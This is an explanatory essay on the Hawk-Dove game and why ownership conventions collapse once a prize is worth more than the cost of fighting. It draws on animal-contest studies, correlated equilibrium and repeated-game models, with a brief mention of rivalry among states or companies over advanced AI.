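# Why Respect for Ownership Breaks Down When a Prize Is Worth More Than the Fight

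## The Hawk-Dove game and the rule that owners keep what they hold

The Hawk-Dove game models a contest between two rivals over one prize. Biologists built it in the 1970s to explain why animals so often settle disputes over territory, food or mates without injuring each other. The outcome is most puzzling when one rival already holds the prize. In California, males of the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio zelicaon* occupy hilltops, where virgin females go to mate, and there are more males than hilltops. When a strange male reaches an occupied hilltop, the occupant challenges him and he leaves without a long fight. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, the biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) saw no obvious reason why the occupant should be the better fighter or gain more from the hilltop, so the newcomer's retreat needs another explanation.

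In the Hawk-Dove game, the newcomer leaves because the occupant will fight, and losing would harm the newcomer more than the hilltop would benefit him. Being there first is only a cue that both males can recognise. This explanation fails once the benefit of the prize exceeds the harm from losing.

### Where the model came from

Before the 1970s, most biologists thought animals fought with restraint because restraint was good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted that this fully explained it, since selection between groups is strong only in special circumstances. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. A male that bit ought to win more mates and leave more offspring, so why had biting not spread?

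Maynard Smith and Price simulated five fighting styles on a computer, with 2,000 contests for each pairing. An animal earned 60 points for a win, lost 100 for a serious injury, and lost nothing if it retreated unhurt. In a population of all-out fighters, each fighter averaged −19.5 points per contest, while an animal that fled at the first dangerous blow averaged +19.5, because it earned points for the time and energy it saved. All-out fighting therefore could not last, but fighting conventionally and hitting back only when the opponent escalated did.

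Maynard Smith and Price also found that all-out fighting would be the best strategy if retreating unhurt were as bad as a serious injury. They had in mind a species in which each animal fights only once in its life and all its offspring depend on the outcome. In their main simulation, restraint did well partly because a male that backed down could expect other chances to mate.

### The four payoffs

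The textbook version now has only two moves. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove makes a show of wanting the prize but gives way if the other side fights. V is the value of the prize, and C is the cost that the loser of a fight bears. (Maynard Smith and Parker, who set out this table in 1976, wrote D for the cost.) The right-hand column uses V = 2 and C = 6, as does the rest of the section.

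| Move | Opponent's move | Average payoff | With V = 2, C = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Hawk | (V − C)/2 | −2 |
| Hawk | Dove | V | 2 |
| Dove | Hawk | 0 | 0 |
| Dove | Dove | V/2 | 1 |

When two evenly matched Hawks fight, each gains V half the time and loses C half the time. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the prize without a fight. When two Doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the whole prize, so each gains V/2 on average.

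For animals, V and C both stand for changes in expected offspring. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) gives the example of two birds that want the same territory. The loser still breeds, but somewhere worse, so V is the difference in expected offspring between the two sites. Maynard Smith added that human conflicts lack this common scale, because people have no agreed way to weigh money against injury or death. That makes it much harder to say whether V exceeds C in a human dispute than in the model.

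The players do not need to reason about any of this, because in a population of animals, strategies with higher payoffs become more common through reproduction. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) applies the same logic to strategies that people pass on socially.

### Stable strategies and the share of Hawks

Maynard Smith and Price introduced the idea that biologists use to solve such games, the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. It is a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can outdo. For the exact definition, write E(J, I) for the average payoff of playing J against an opponent who plays I. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

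- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that J does worse than I in a population of I-players; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that J does equally well against I-players but worse when it meets its own kind.

Neither Hawk nor Dove passes this test when V = 2 and C = 6. In a population of Doves, each earns 1 per contest and a lone Hawk earns 2, so Hawks spread. In a population of Hawks, each loses 2 per contest and a lone Dove earns 0, so Doves spread. If a share p of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk earns an average of −2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p, and a Dove earns 1 − p. The two are equal when p = 1/3. Hawks earn more than Doves below that share and less above it, so the population settles at one-third Hawks.

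The general calculation sets the two average payoffs equal:

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

The solution is p = V/C. Every strategy earns the same against this mixture, so its stability depends on the second half of the definition. Suppose a deviant plays Hawk with a different probability, q. When both face the deviant's strategy, someone who plays Hawk with probability V/C outscores the deviant by (C/2)(V/C − q)², which is always positive, so the mixture is stable. When V is greater than C, no mixture balances the two payoffs and everyone plays Hawk.

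If the share V/C is one third, a third of the animals might always play Hawk, or every animal might play Hawk a third of the time. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) notes that standard theory does not distinguish between these populations.

Either way, the mixture is wasteful. Two Hawks meet in (V/C)² of all contests, which is one in nine here. The average payoff is 2/3, though everyone would earn 1 if nobody fought. If V rises to 5, two Hawks meet in 25 of every 36 contests. Yet escalated fights are not that common in nature, according to Geritz's (2011) lecture notes, *Evolution and the Theory of Games*. The model overpredicts them because it leaves out that real rivals usually differ in some way that both can see.

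### Owners and intruders

Maynard Smith and Parker added such a difference. In each contest one player is the owner and the other the intruder, both know which is which, and over a lifetime each player is as likely to be one as the other. A strategy now has to specify a move for each role, and this allows four pure strategies:

- Hawk: fight in both roles.
- Dove: give way to a fighter in both roles.
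- Bourgeois: fight as owner, give way as intruder. This is the ownership convention.
- Anti-Bourgeois: give way as owner, fight as intruder.

The next table gives one individual's payoff from each strategy when everyone else plays Bourgeois, again with V = 2 and C = 6.

| Strategy | Payoff as owner | Payoff as intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dove | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
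| Hawk | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Anti-Bourgeois | 1 | −2 | −1/2 |

Bourgeois does best against itself, so it is an ESS. When everyone plays it, nobody fights and everyone earns 1, compared with 2/3 in the mixture of Hawks and Doves. The mixture also stops being stable. If a few Bourgeois players appear in it, they earn 2/3 against the mixture, the same as everyone else. But against a Bourgeois player, another Bourgeois player earns 1 and a player of the mixture earns only 1/3, so Bourgeois spreads.

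An intruder who attacks an owner that will fight back earns (V − C)/2 on average, and an intruder who leaves earns 0, so leaving is better exactly when V is less than C. The owner, in turn, does better to stand firm because intruders leave. Ownership serves only to tell the two players apart, so any other visible difference would work as well. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) gives the example of a rule that whoever faces the sun plays Dove.

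Maynard Smith had reached the same conclusion in 1974 for contests of endurance, where whoever holds out longer wins. He wrote that rational players would agree to toss a coin instead of waiting. He showed that natural selection can produce an equivalent result if the contestants in every contest differ in some way that both can recognize, even if the difference has no bearing on who would win. Biologists call such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), he described the result as "almost as if animals could toss a coin". He suspected that the 1976 paper was cited so often partly because field workers wanted to prove it wrong.

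Some experiments fit the idea well. Hans Kummer put a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for fifteen minutes while a second male watched. The second male left the pair alone when Kummer let him in. Kummer later reversed the males' roles and used a new female, and again the first arrival kept her, so a difference in the males' strength cannot explain both results. Maynard Smith and Parker allowed that the first male may have had slightly more to lose, having already spent effort on the female. With the hilltop butterflies, a researcher named Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks and then released both at once. Each had been the occupant, so ownership no longer distinguished them, and they had a long and damaging fight.

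Jacques and Dill (1980), in *Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests*, looked for a case in which the owner had nothing to protect. They watched female zebra spiders on an artificial wall. Spiders that were sitting still when a contest began won 74 of 80 contests, while wandering spiders won 84 of 224. A spider stayed in one place for about six minutes on average and caught much of its prey elsewhere, and hungry spiders were no keener to hold their ground than fed ones. Jacques and Dill still thought that cases like this are probably rare. Kokko and colleagues report, but dispute, a consensus among biologists that owners usually prove, on close study, to have some real advantage, in strength or in what the territory is worth to them. The model shows that the convention can exist without such advantages, though they would strengthen it.

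### The mirror-image rule

Swapping the labels "owner" and "intruder" does not change any number in the calculation, so anti-Bourgeois, in which owners give up their place to new arrivals, is also an ESS whenever V is less than C. A population that follows it avoids fights just as well.

In one animal, owners seem to give way to intruders. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams, American Scientist, 1998) describes *Oecobius civitas*, a tiny Mexican spider that lives on the undersides of rocks. When a spider loses its hiding place, it enters a neighbour's. The neighbour leaves without a struggle and enters another spider's hole, and so on until one of them finds an empty hole.

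The opposite rule, under which owners give way to intruders, is almost unknown in nature, and the basic game does not explain why. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* states that the two rules are exactly symmetric, and that a modeller has to add some further difference between owners and intruders to break the symmetry. Parker, quoted by Jacques and Dill, suggested one weakness of the opposite rule, which is that a displaced owner could walk a little way off and come back as a newcomer, and the new owner would then have to leave. The existence of two possible rules matters less than it might seem for when conventions fail, because both depend on the same inequality.

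### What the model takes for granted

The table describes a single encounter between equally strong strangers. Maynard Smith and Parker set aside quarrels between territorial neighbours because neighbours remember earlier meetings and adjust to them. If the owner would win most fights, an intruder can be worse off for attacking even when V is somewhat larger than C.

In the Hawk-Dove game, one side gets the whole prize. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) defines the prize as a good that "cannot be split". Other accounts have two Doves share the prize, which gives each the same expected payoff, V/2. But rivals who can divide a prize can also bargain over how to divide it, and the game has no move for bargaining.

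Finally, V and C are constants in the game, which Kokko and colleagues regard as a logical mistake. Where fights are frequent, a territory is worth less to its owner because more challengers come. V and C then depend on how the population behaves, so fixing them in advance assumes part of the result the model is meant to derive.

People ask whether contests over advanced AI break the condition V < C, because the first state or company to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. If that prize is worth more than the harm from losing a fight, then in this model a rival that is behind has no reason to let the leader keep it.

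## Why no convention survives when the prize is worth more than the fight

Once V exceeds C, attacking an owner brings a net gain on average, even though the owner fights back, so a single Hawk can enter a population that respects ownership and outscore everyone in it. Hawks then multiply until nobody respects ownership.

### How Hawks take over

Suppose everyone plays Bourgeois except one Hawk. In half its contests the Hawk is the owner, the intruder gives way, and the Hawk gets V. In the other half it is the intruder, the owner fights, and the Hawk gets (V − C)/2 on average. Its overall average is:

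½ · V + ½ · (V − C)/2 = 3V/4 − C/4

A Bourgeois player facing another Bourgeois player gets V as owner and nothing as intruder, an average of V/2. A Hawk facing Bourgeois players averages (V − C)/4 more than that, so it does better exactly when V is greater than C.

If V = 6 and C = 2, the Hawk and its neighbours all get 6 as owners. As intruders, the Hawk gets 2 and its neighbours get nothing. Averaged over the two roles, the Hawk earns 4 and its neighbours earn 3.

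The Hawk's lead does not shrink as Hawks become common. Hawks and Bourgeois players both fight when they are owners, so every intruder faces a fighting owner whichever strategy that owner follows. An intruder who attacks averages 2, and one who leaves gets 0, so Hawks stay exactly 1 ahead overall. Payoffs fall for everyone in the meantime. When half the population plays Hawk, a Hawk earns 3, which is what everybody earned before the first Hawk appeared, and a Bourgeois player earns 2. When all are Hawks, each earns 2. Nobody can get back to 3 alone, because a lone Bourgeois player among Hawks earns 1 and a lone Dove earns 0. (The last step assumes that the prize is still worth 6 when everyone fights over it, which is the kind of assumption that Kokko and colleagues object to.)

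The mirror-image rule depends on the same inequality and fails in the same way.

The threshold also stays at V = C however rarely a player gets to be an owner. In Yee's *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, people wander around looking for land, and owners are rarer when plots are scarcer. If a player is the owner in a fraction f of its contests, the Hawk's advantage is (1 − f)(V − C)/2, so above the threshold Hawks spread faster when fewer people own land. Yee writes that respect for possession there "does not resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma", and likens the situation to nations fighting over land and oil fields.

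Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a version of the contest in which each rival chooses how far to escalate, and the fight stops at the lower of the two limits. When the prize is worth less than the fight, a stable population contains contestants with many different limits, which are lower on average when injuries are worse. Once the prize is worth more, everyone escalates as far as possible.

### From Chicken to a prisoner's dilemma

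The table shows what happened to the game when V rose from 2 to 6 and C fell from 6 to 2.

| What happens | Payoff | V = 2, C = 6 | V = 6, C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You fight, your rival gives way | V | 2 | 6 |
| Both give way | V/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both fight | (V − C)/2 | −2 | 2 |
| You give way, your rival fights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the V = 2 column the worst outcome is a fight. This game is called Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. In the V = 6 column the worst outcome is giving way to a rival who fights, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) defines a prisoner's dilemma by the order of its four payoffs. Exploiting a cooperative partner gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and,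 lowest, being exploited.

In Chicken, your best move depends on what your rival will do. You should fight if he will give way, and give way if he will fight. An ownership convention is useful because it helps you predict his move. In the prisoner's dilemma, Hawk is strictly dominant, meaning that fighting is better whatever your rival does. It earns 2 instead of 0 against a Hawk, and 6 instead of 3 against a Dove, so predicting his move no longer changes yours.

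A fight between two Hawks wastes C however large the prize is, so they share V − C, while two rivals who settle without fighting share V. Fighting destroys a third of the prize when V = 6 and C = 2, and a tenth when V = 10C. As the prize grows, fighting wastes a smaller fraction of it, but the temptation to attack keeps growing.

When V = C, an intruder gets 0 on average whether he attacks or leaves. A Hawk among Bourgeois players then earns the same as they do, and neither strategy beats the other when Hawks become common, so nothing in the model keeps Hawks rare. Geritz shows that the game with owners and intruders has no ESS at all in this case. If owners sometimes fail to fight, even by mistake, attacking is better than leaving.

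### Why a better signal would not help

Ownership is only one possible signal, and perhaps another could prevent fights where ownership fails. The economist Robert Aumann's concept of correlated equilibrium covers all such signals. Imagine a mediator who picks a pair of moves at random, using probabilities that both players know, and tells each player only his own recommended move. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. The ownership convention is a simple case, in which who happened to arrive first determines the recommended moves.

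Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives an example of Chicken in which the players get 6 each if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. A mediator picks with equal probability among the three pairs of moves that avoid a clash and tells each player only their own move. If he advises you to give way, your rival is equally likely to have received either recommendation. Obeying earns you (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and disobeying earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so you obey. Each player averages 5.

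In his example of a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 6 and the other gets 0. The players could average 3 each by tossing a coin over who gets the 6, but the loser of the toss would defect to get 1 instead of 0. An ownership convention with V greater than C works like this coin toss and fails for the same reason.

The general proof for the Hawk-Dove game takes one line. Suppose the mediator recommends Dove to you. Let a be the probability that he recommends Dove to you and Hawk to your rival, and b the probability that he recommends Dove to both. Switching to Hawk gains you (V − C)/2 against a Hawk and V/2 against a Dove, so you obey only if:

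a · (V − C)/2 + b · V/2 ≤ 0

When V is greater than C, the sum of the two terms is positive unless a and b are both zero. The mediator can therefore never recommend Dove, and the only correlated equilibrium is that both sides fight. When V is less than C, the first term is negative, and you will obey a recommendation to play Dove as long as your rival is likely enough to play Hawk. With V = 2 and C = 6, b can be at most 2a.

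*Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell* (Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev, 2017) classifies all the symmetric correlated equilibria of games with two players and two moves. In the Hawk-Dove game, there is a whole range of equilibria when the prize V is worth less than the cost of fighting C, but the only equilibrium is mutual fighting when V is greater than C. When V = C, any arrangement in which the two sides never both give way is an equilibrium, so ownership conventions survive, but only because the two values are equal. According to *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025), a stricter version of the concept never recommends a move that another move always matches and sometimes beats. Dove is such a move at V = C, so the stricter version eliminates ownership conventions there too.

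The result also applies to animals, which have no mediator. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves that, in contests where the roles make no difference to the payoffs, the stable outcomes are exactly the correlated equilibria that are symmetric and strict, meaning that disobeying always lowers the payoff. So when the prize is worth more than the fight, natural selection cannot stabilise a convention based on any arbitrary cue, whether ownership, the direction of the sun or the colour of a crest.

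Making players decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing his advice would not help either. This test is easier to pass, because a player who opts out must do so without knowing which contests the mediator would have awarded to him. For the ownership convention, the test compares V/2 with 3V/4 − C/4, which is the invasion calculation again. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) includes a proof that, in this kind of equilibrium too, the mediator recommends only the strictly dominant move when there is one.

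### When one side is stronger

So far each side has had an even chance of winning. If the intruder wins with probability p, attacking an owner who fights back earns pV − (1 − p)C, and it beats leaving when:

pV > (1 − p)C

| Intruder's chance of winning | Attack pays if V exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9C |
| 1/4 | 3C |
| 1/2 | C |
| 3/4 | C/3 |
| 9/10 | C/9 |

An intruder who would win one fight in four should leave the owner alone unless the prize, V, is worth more than three times the cost of losing, C. If V = 6 and C = 2, he is indifferent. An intruder who would win three in four should attack even when the prize is worth much less than C. The owner would then win only one fight in four, so he should give up the prize without a fight unless it is worth more than 3C.

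So rivals can still avoid fighting above the threshold if they are unequal enough. With V = 6 and C = 2, the weaker side should give way whenever its chance of winning is below a quarter. Maynard Smith and Parker found that a "paradoxical" rule, under which the stronger side gives way, can be stable below the threshold if injuries are serious and strength is an unreliable guide to who would win. Above the threshold it is never stable, because the stronger side always gains by fighting. Observers could easily mistake deference to strength for respect for ownership, since territory holders tend to be strong. The difference would show when a much stronger intruder arrived, because the owner would give way.

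Deference to strength also requires the rivals to agree about who is stronger. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a case in which large animals always beat small ones, but each animal misjudges its opponent's relative size a third of the time. Attacking opponents that look smaller and retreating from those that look larger was stable only when V was no more than about 4.8 times C. With perfect judgement, V would have no upper limit, because a small animal would know that it could not beat a large one. Once V exceeded C, animals that judged each other to be equal in size always fought.

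### When giving way has a cost

In the standard game, giving way costs nothing. That suits an animal that can look for another territory, but it does not suit a contestant whose position gets worse because a rival holds the prize. Let L be what it costs to give way, and let C be everything that the loser of a fight suffers, including any harm it would also have suffered by giving way. Evenly matched rivals then fight when (V − C)/2 is greater than −L, or:

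V + 2L > C

At even odds, a side that gives way always loses L, while a side that fights loses C only half the time, so L counts double in the condition for fighting, V + 2L > C. If the prize V is 2 and the loss from defeat C is 6, an ownership convention holds when giving way is free and collapses once L exceeds 2. If the odds are uneven, a side with probability p of winning does better by fighting when pV + L > (1 − p)C. With the same V and C, an intruder with a one-in-four chance of winning would attack once L exceeds 4.

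The threat of defeat deters little if giving way brings most of the same harm. Suppose C consists of an injury, c, plus the same L that the loser would have suffered by giving way. The condition becomes V + L > c, so a contestant should compare the prize plus the loss from giving way with the extra harm that a fight brings. Arguments about whether a particular prize is past the threshold can easily go wrong by counting all of the defeated side's suffering as harm from fighting.

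When L is as large as C, evenly matched rivals fight for any prize at all. Maynard Smith and Price found all-out fighting to be best in this case. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, describe the extreme case, in which the loser has no chance of reproducing later. Even the weaker animal then has no incentive to withdraw, and the theory predicts fights to the death. They conclude that an animal's prospects after the contest explain when fighting becomes dangerous better than the threat of retaliation does.

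### When the same rivals meet again

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can sometimes cooperate because each fears what the other will do next time. The same fear can sustain an ownership convention even when the prize is worth more than the fight.

Suppose two rivals meet repeatedly, and chance decides each time who is the owner. They respect ownership until one of them breaks the rule, and then they fight in every later round. This threat is credible because fighting is the best reply to a rival who fights. Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one. It is less than 1 if players are impatient or if there may be no next round.

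An intruder who leaves gets nothing now and an average of V/2 in every later round. An intruder who attacks gets (V − C)/2 now and the same in every later round. Attacking therefore gains (V − C)/2 once and loses C/2 in each round after that. All the later rounds together have a weight of δ/(1 − δ), so respect holds if:

δ/(1 − δ) · C/2 ≥ (V − C)/2, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − C/V

The required weight δ is 0.5 when V is twice C and 0.9 when V is ten times C. If δ is the probability of another round, the rivals must expect at least V/C − 1 more contests, which is one for a prize worth 2C and nine for a prize worth 10C. The requirement rises with the prize because attacking becomes more tempting while the punishment stays at C/2 per round.

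Ownership is an arbitrary cue, but it is still useful here. If the rivals instead agreed always to play Dove, each would be tempted in every round to grab the whole prize from a rival who would not resist. That agreement requires a weight of V/(V + C), which is 0.67 for V = 2C and 0.91 for V = 10C. The ownership rule requires one fewer expected contest, because an intruder who breaks it has to fight for the prize.

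The calculation shows that respect is possible, but permanent fighting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game at any value of δ. Laboratory evidence suggests that people often end up there. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the choices of 2,415 people who played prisoner's dilemmas, most of them in games that repeated and ended at random with a known probability. Experienced players cooperated much more when the game was likely to continue. But most people did not always cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium, and cooperation became rarer as the temptation to defect increased. They measured temptation as the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In the Hawk-Dove game this ratio is V/C. It never exceeds 2.57 in the pooled experiments, so they provide little evidence about a prize worth ten times the cost. Owner and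 intruder roles, which the players did not have, might also have made cooperation easier.

If both rivals know which round is the last, the arrangement fails. Nobody can punish an attack in the last round, so both sides fight in it. An attack in the round before can't be punished either, because they will fight in the last round anyway. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

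### When winning ends the contests

Repetition protects an owner only if an intruder who gives way today can expect to be the owner later. The intruder's value of the future is what he can expect to gain later if he gives way now.

If whoever holds the prize after this contest keeps it for good, and it yields V in every round from now on, an intruder who gives way will never be the owner. His rival also cannot punish him in later rounds for fighting. He therefore chooses between getting nothing and an even chance of a prize worth V/(1 − δ) in total.

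When V = 2 and C = 6, an ownership convention is stable in a single contest. But if δ is 0.9, the permanent prize is worth 20, and attacking earns (20 − 6)/2 = 7 on average. Patience helps to sustain respect when contests repeat, but here it raises the value of the prize above the cost of the fight.

In a less extreme case, peace leaves the next round open to both players, while a fight eliminates the loser. An intruder who gives way then expects half of all later prizes, and one who attacks has an even chance of getting all of them, which is worth the same. The later rounds cancel out, so the advantage of attacking is (V − C)/2, as in a single contest. When V is greater than C, the convention therefore fails however patient the players are.

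Patience does positive harm if peace is expensive to maintain. In McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, two rivals spend money in every period on arms, or on lawyers, to hold their positions, and a fight spares the winner that expense forever. To put this into the Hawk-Dove game, let each side spend e per round for as long as both remain. The advantage of attacking becomes:

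(V − C)/2 + e · δ/(1 − δ)

With V = 2, C = 6 and e = 0.5, a player does better by attacking once δ is above 0.8, although each round's prize is worth only a third of the cost of losing. This reverses the usual lesson about repeated games, that players who care more about the future cooperate more easily. In McBride and Skaperdas's own model, rivals may divide the prize in each period, but they can still fight because they cannot sign a long-term contract to limit their spending on arms.

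Neither side in these calculations is mistaken. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argue in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that war can be worthwhile even without the misperceptions or secrets about strength that economists and political scientists often use to explain it, because a side that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage. McBride and Skaperdas cite the First World War, which continued after trench warfare had made clear to everyone how evenly matched the armies were and how destructive the fighting was. They suggest that each side kept going partly for the chance of lasting dominance, though that is only one reading of the war.

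In a laboratory test of the idea, people chose between a certain payoff from settling and a gamble on conflict. They generally chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue, and the difference was clearest in comparison with games that were certain to end after one round.

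## Prizes whose value depends on whether owners are respected

The threshold V = C treats V and C as fixed, but for a territory both depend on how other animals treat owners. Grafen (1987) argued in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that respect for ownership tends to undermine itself, because it makes territories more valuable and leaves animals that have no territory with less to lose.

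### How respect changes V and C

Grafen accepted the threshold but doubted that V is less than C in important contests. Respect for ownership raises V, because whoever wins a territory will probably hold it for a long time if intruders give way, but will probably lose it soon if they attack.

Respect for owners also lowers C. Grafen defines C as the difference in expected future offspring between an animal that fights and loses and one that retreats, so C can't be larger than the animal's value of the future. If only owners breed and everyone respects them, an animal without a territory can breed only if it finds a vacant one. When vacancies are very rare, it will probably never breed, so it loses almost no expected offspring even if losing a fight always kills it.

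Suppose an owner can expect 8 offspring and the loser of a fight always dies. If an intruder that leaves can still expect 6, because vacancies come up often, then V is 8 − 6 = 2 and C is 6, so the intruder should leave. If it can expect only 2 after leaving, then V is 6 and C is 2, so it should attack. Fights are equally deadly in both cases, but the difference in the intruder's prospects produces the two pairs of values from the earlier tables.

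Grafen made the argument in words, but it is easy to put his definitions into a formula if death is the only cost of losing. Let W be the number of offspring an owner can expect, F the number an intruder can expect if it leaves, and d the probability that the loser dies. Then V = W − F and C = dF, and attacking an equally strong owner pays when:

W > (1 + d)F

If losers always die, attacking is worthwhile when F is less than half of W. If one loser in four dies, it is worthwhile when F is less than four-fifths of W.

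Grafen named three conditions that together make Bourgeois unstable: territories last for some time, animals need one to reproduce, and vacant territories are rare. Small departures from these conditions make little difference. His contrasting example was the speckled wood butterfly, whose males hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. A patch may be gone in two hours and new ones keep appearing, so holding one is worth little, lacking one does little harm, and Bourgeois could be stable.

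The argument also applies when owners are the better fighters. If losing means death, an intruder should attack whenever its chance of winning exceeds F/W. With W = 8 and F = 0.5, any chance above one in sixteen is enough. Unequal strength can prevent fights over a prize worth more than C, but the less the weaker side can expect from giving way, the more unequal the two sides must be. Grafen concluded that owners of long-term territories would have to fight for them, because a display of strength would not deter an intruder with no other prospects.

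### Conventions that create desperados

Grafen used the term "desperado effect" for cases where animals are ready to fight because they have nothing to lose. Ownership is only one of the conventions that can produce this effect. He called an asymmetry divisive if respecting it means that some animals, from some point in their lives, would lose every contest.

Adult size is divisive if it is fixed and only the winners of contests breed, because the smallest animal would lose every dispute under a rule that favours size and so has no reason to follow it. A young animal does have a reason to follow a rule that favours age, because it will one day be old itself, and by dying in a fight it would give up the offspring it could expect then. A rule that favours the young is divisive, since an old animal would lose every contest for the rest of its life.

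In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, no animal always loses under the ownership convention, because each is sometimes the owner. The desperado effect appears when the same animals are always the intruders.

Grafen concluded that Bourgeois can be stable only in fights whose outcome matters little to the animals. Maynard Smith had cited male lions, which settle disputes over a female in heat by letting the first male keep her. Grafen replied that access to females overall is all-important to a male lion, but each contest decides access to only one. He expected serious fighting over long-term territories, with total losses roughly proportional to the number of animals without a territory. That removes much of the convention's appeal, because biologists had valued it for explaining why animals hold back.

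Grafen had to explain why owners usually win in the field. An animal looking for a territory must find out quickly which ones are vacant, so it enters, provokes any owner into appearing, and leaves. It may also make short attacks to find the weakest owner before committing to an all-out fight. An observer would then see an intruder leave many times and fight seriously only once, although the earlier visits were preparation for that fight. The stronger animals would hold the territories, and others would defer to their strength. Grafen distinguished this respect for owners from respect for ownership itself.

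### Fights that open up territories

When many intruders attack, V falls, and C rises because a loser that survives has a fair chance of a territory later. Grafen noted both effects but did not calculate where a population would settle as a result, which Kokko and colleagues did in 2006.

Their model contains territory owners and floaters, which are animals without a territory. The unit of time is the time an owner takes to produce one offspring, and every offspring starts life as a floater. Owners die of natural causes at rate m and floaters at rate k. When an owner dies naturally, a nearby floater takes the vacant territory. Each floater visits r occupied territories per unit of time, and at each visit each animal either fights or gives way. Rivals are equally strong, and the loser of a fight dies with probability d. Natural selection shapes how often owners and floaters fight.

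Suppose owners always fight, and floaters attack in a fraction y of their visits. Each territory produces one new floater per unit of time, and in a steady population the same number must leave the pool. Floaters leave it by dying naturally, by filling vacancies, and through deadly fights. Each death in a fight removes exactly one floater, because either the floater dies or it takes the dead owner's place. The number of floaters per territory is therefore:

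n = (1 − m)/(k + r·d·y)

A floater can get a territory by fighting or by waiting, and either way it risks dying first. Floaters lose as many fights as they win, and a fraction d of the losers die, so an average of d floaters die for each territory gained by fighting. Floaters that wait find vacancies at rate m/n and die at rate k, so an average of kn/m die for each territory gained by waiting. Attacking is the better strategy when d is less than kn/m.

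The number of floaters links one animal's choice to everyone else's. When more floaters attack, more of them die, fewer compete for each vacancy, and waiting becomes safer. Kokko and colleagues compare two populations that differ only in how deadly fights are, with m = k = 0.5 and r = 10. Their equations give these values:

| Chance that a loser dies | Visits in which floaters attack | Deaths per territory gained by waiting | Deaths per territory gained by fighting | V/C |
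|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | one in ten | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | all | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | none | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | all | 0.33 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

When half of all losers die, the population settles where floaters attack on one visit in ten. Full respect for owners cannot last, because with no attacks there is one floater for each territory, and attacking is half as dangerous as waiting. General fighting cannot last either, because it leaves one floater for every eleven territories, and waiting is then much safer.

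At that point V equals C. In the standard game that would be a coincidence, but here the animals' behaviour changes V and C until they are equal. This doesn't always happen. When only one loser in ten dies, general fighting lowers V from 10 times C to 1.5 times C. V is still greater than C, so everyone keeps fighting.

### Four possible outcomes

The model has four possible stable outcomes.

| Outcome | Behaviour | Condition |
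|---|---|---|
| Full respect | Owners fight, floaters always give way | m > 1/(1 + d) |
| Partial respect | Owners fight, floaters sometimes attack | Neither full respect nor no respect is stable |
| No respect | Both always fight | m·d·(k + r·d) < k(1 − m) |
| Paradoxical | Owners give way, floaters always attack | (1 − m)·r·d/k + m(1 + d) > 1 |

For almost any set of rates, exactly one of full respect, partial respect and no respect is stable. The paradoxical outcome is always possible at rates that allow full or partial respect, and sometimes at rates that lead to no respect.

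Full respect requires owners to die often and fights to be dangerous. An owner that nobody attacks leaves 1/m offspring on average. This number must be below 1 + d for full respect, and above one for the population to survive. Even if every loser dies (d = 1), full respect is therefore possible only if an unchallenged owner leaves between one and two offspring. The floaters' death rate does not affect this condition, because when floaters die faster, fewer of them compete for each vacancy, and the two effects cancel out.

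When no one respects ownership, the floaters are Grafen's desperados. Because owners live long, floaters rarely find a vacancy. They also die quickly, and losing a fight is not very dangerous. For example, suppose an unchallenged owner leaves ten offspring, with m = k = 0.1 and r = 5. The condition in the table then implies that floaters start to give way only if more than about 41% of losers die.

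Between these two cases there is partial respect, in which the fraction of visits that lead to an attack is:

y = k[1 − (1 + d)m]/(r·d²·m)

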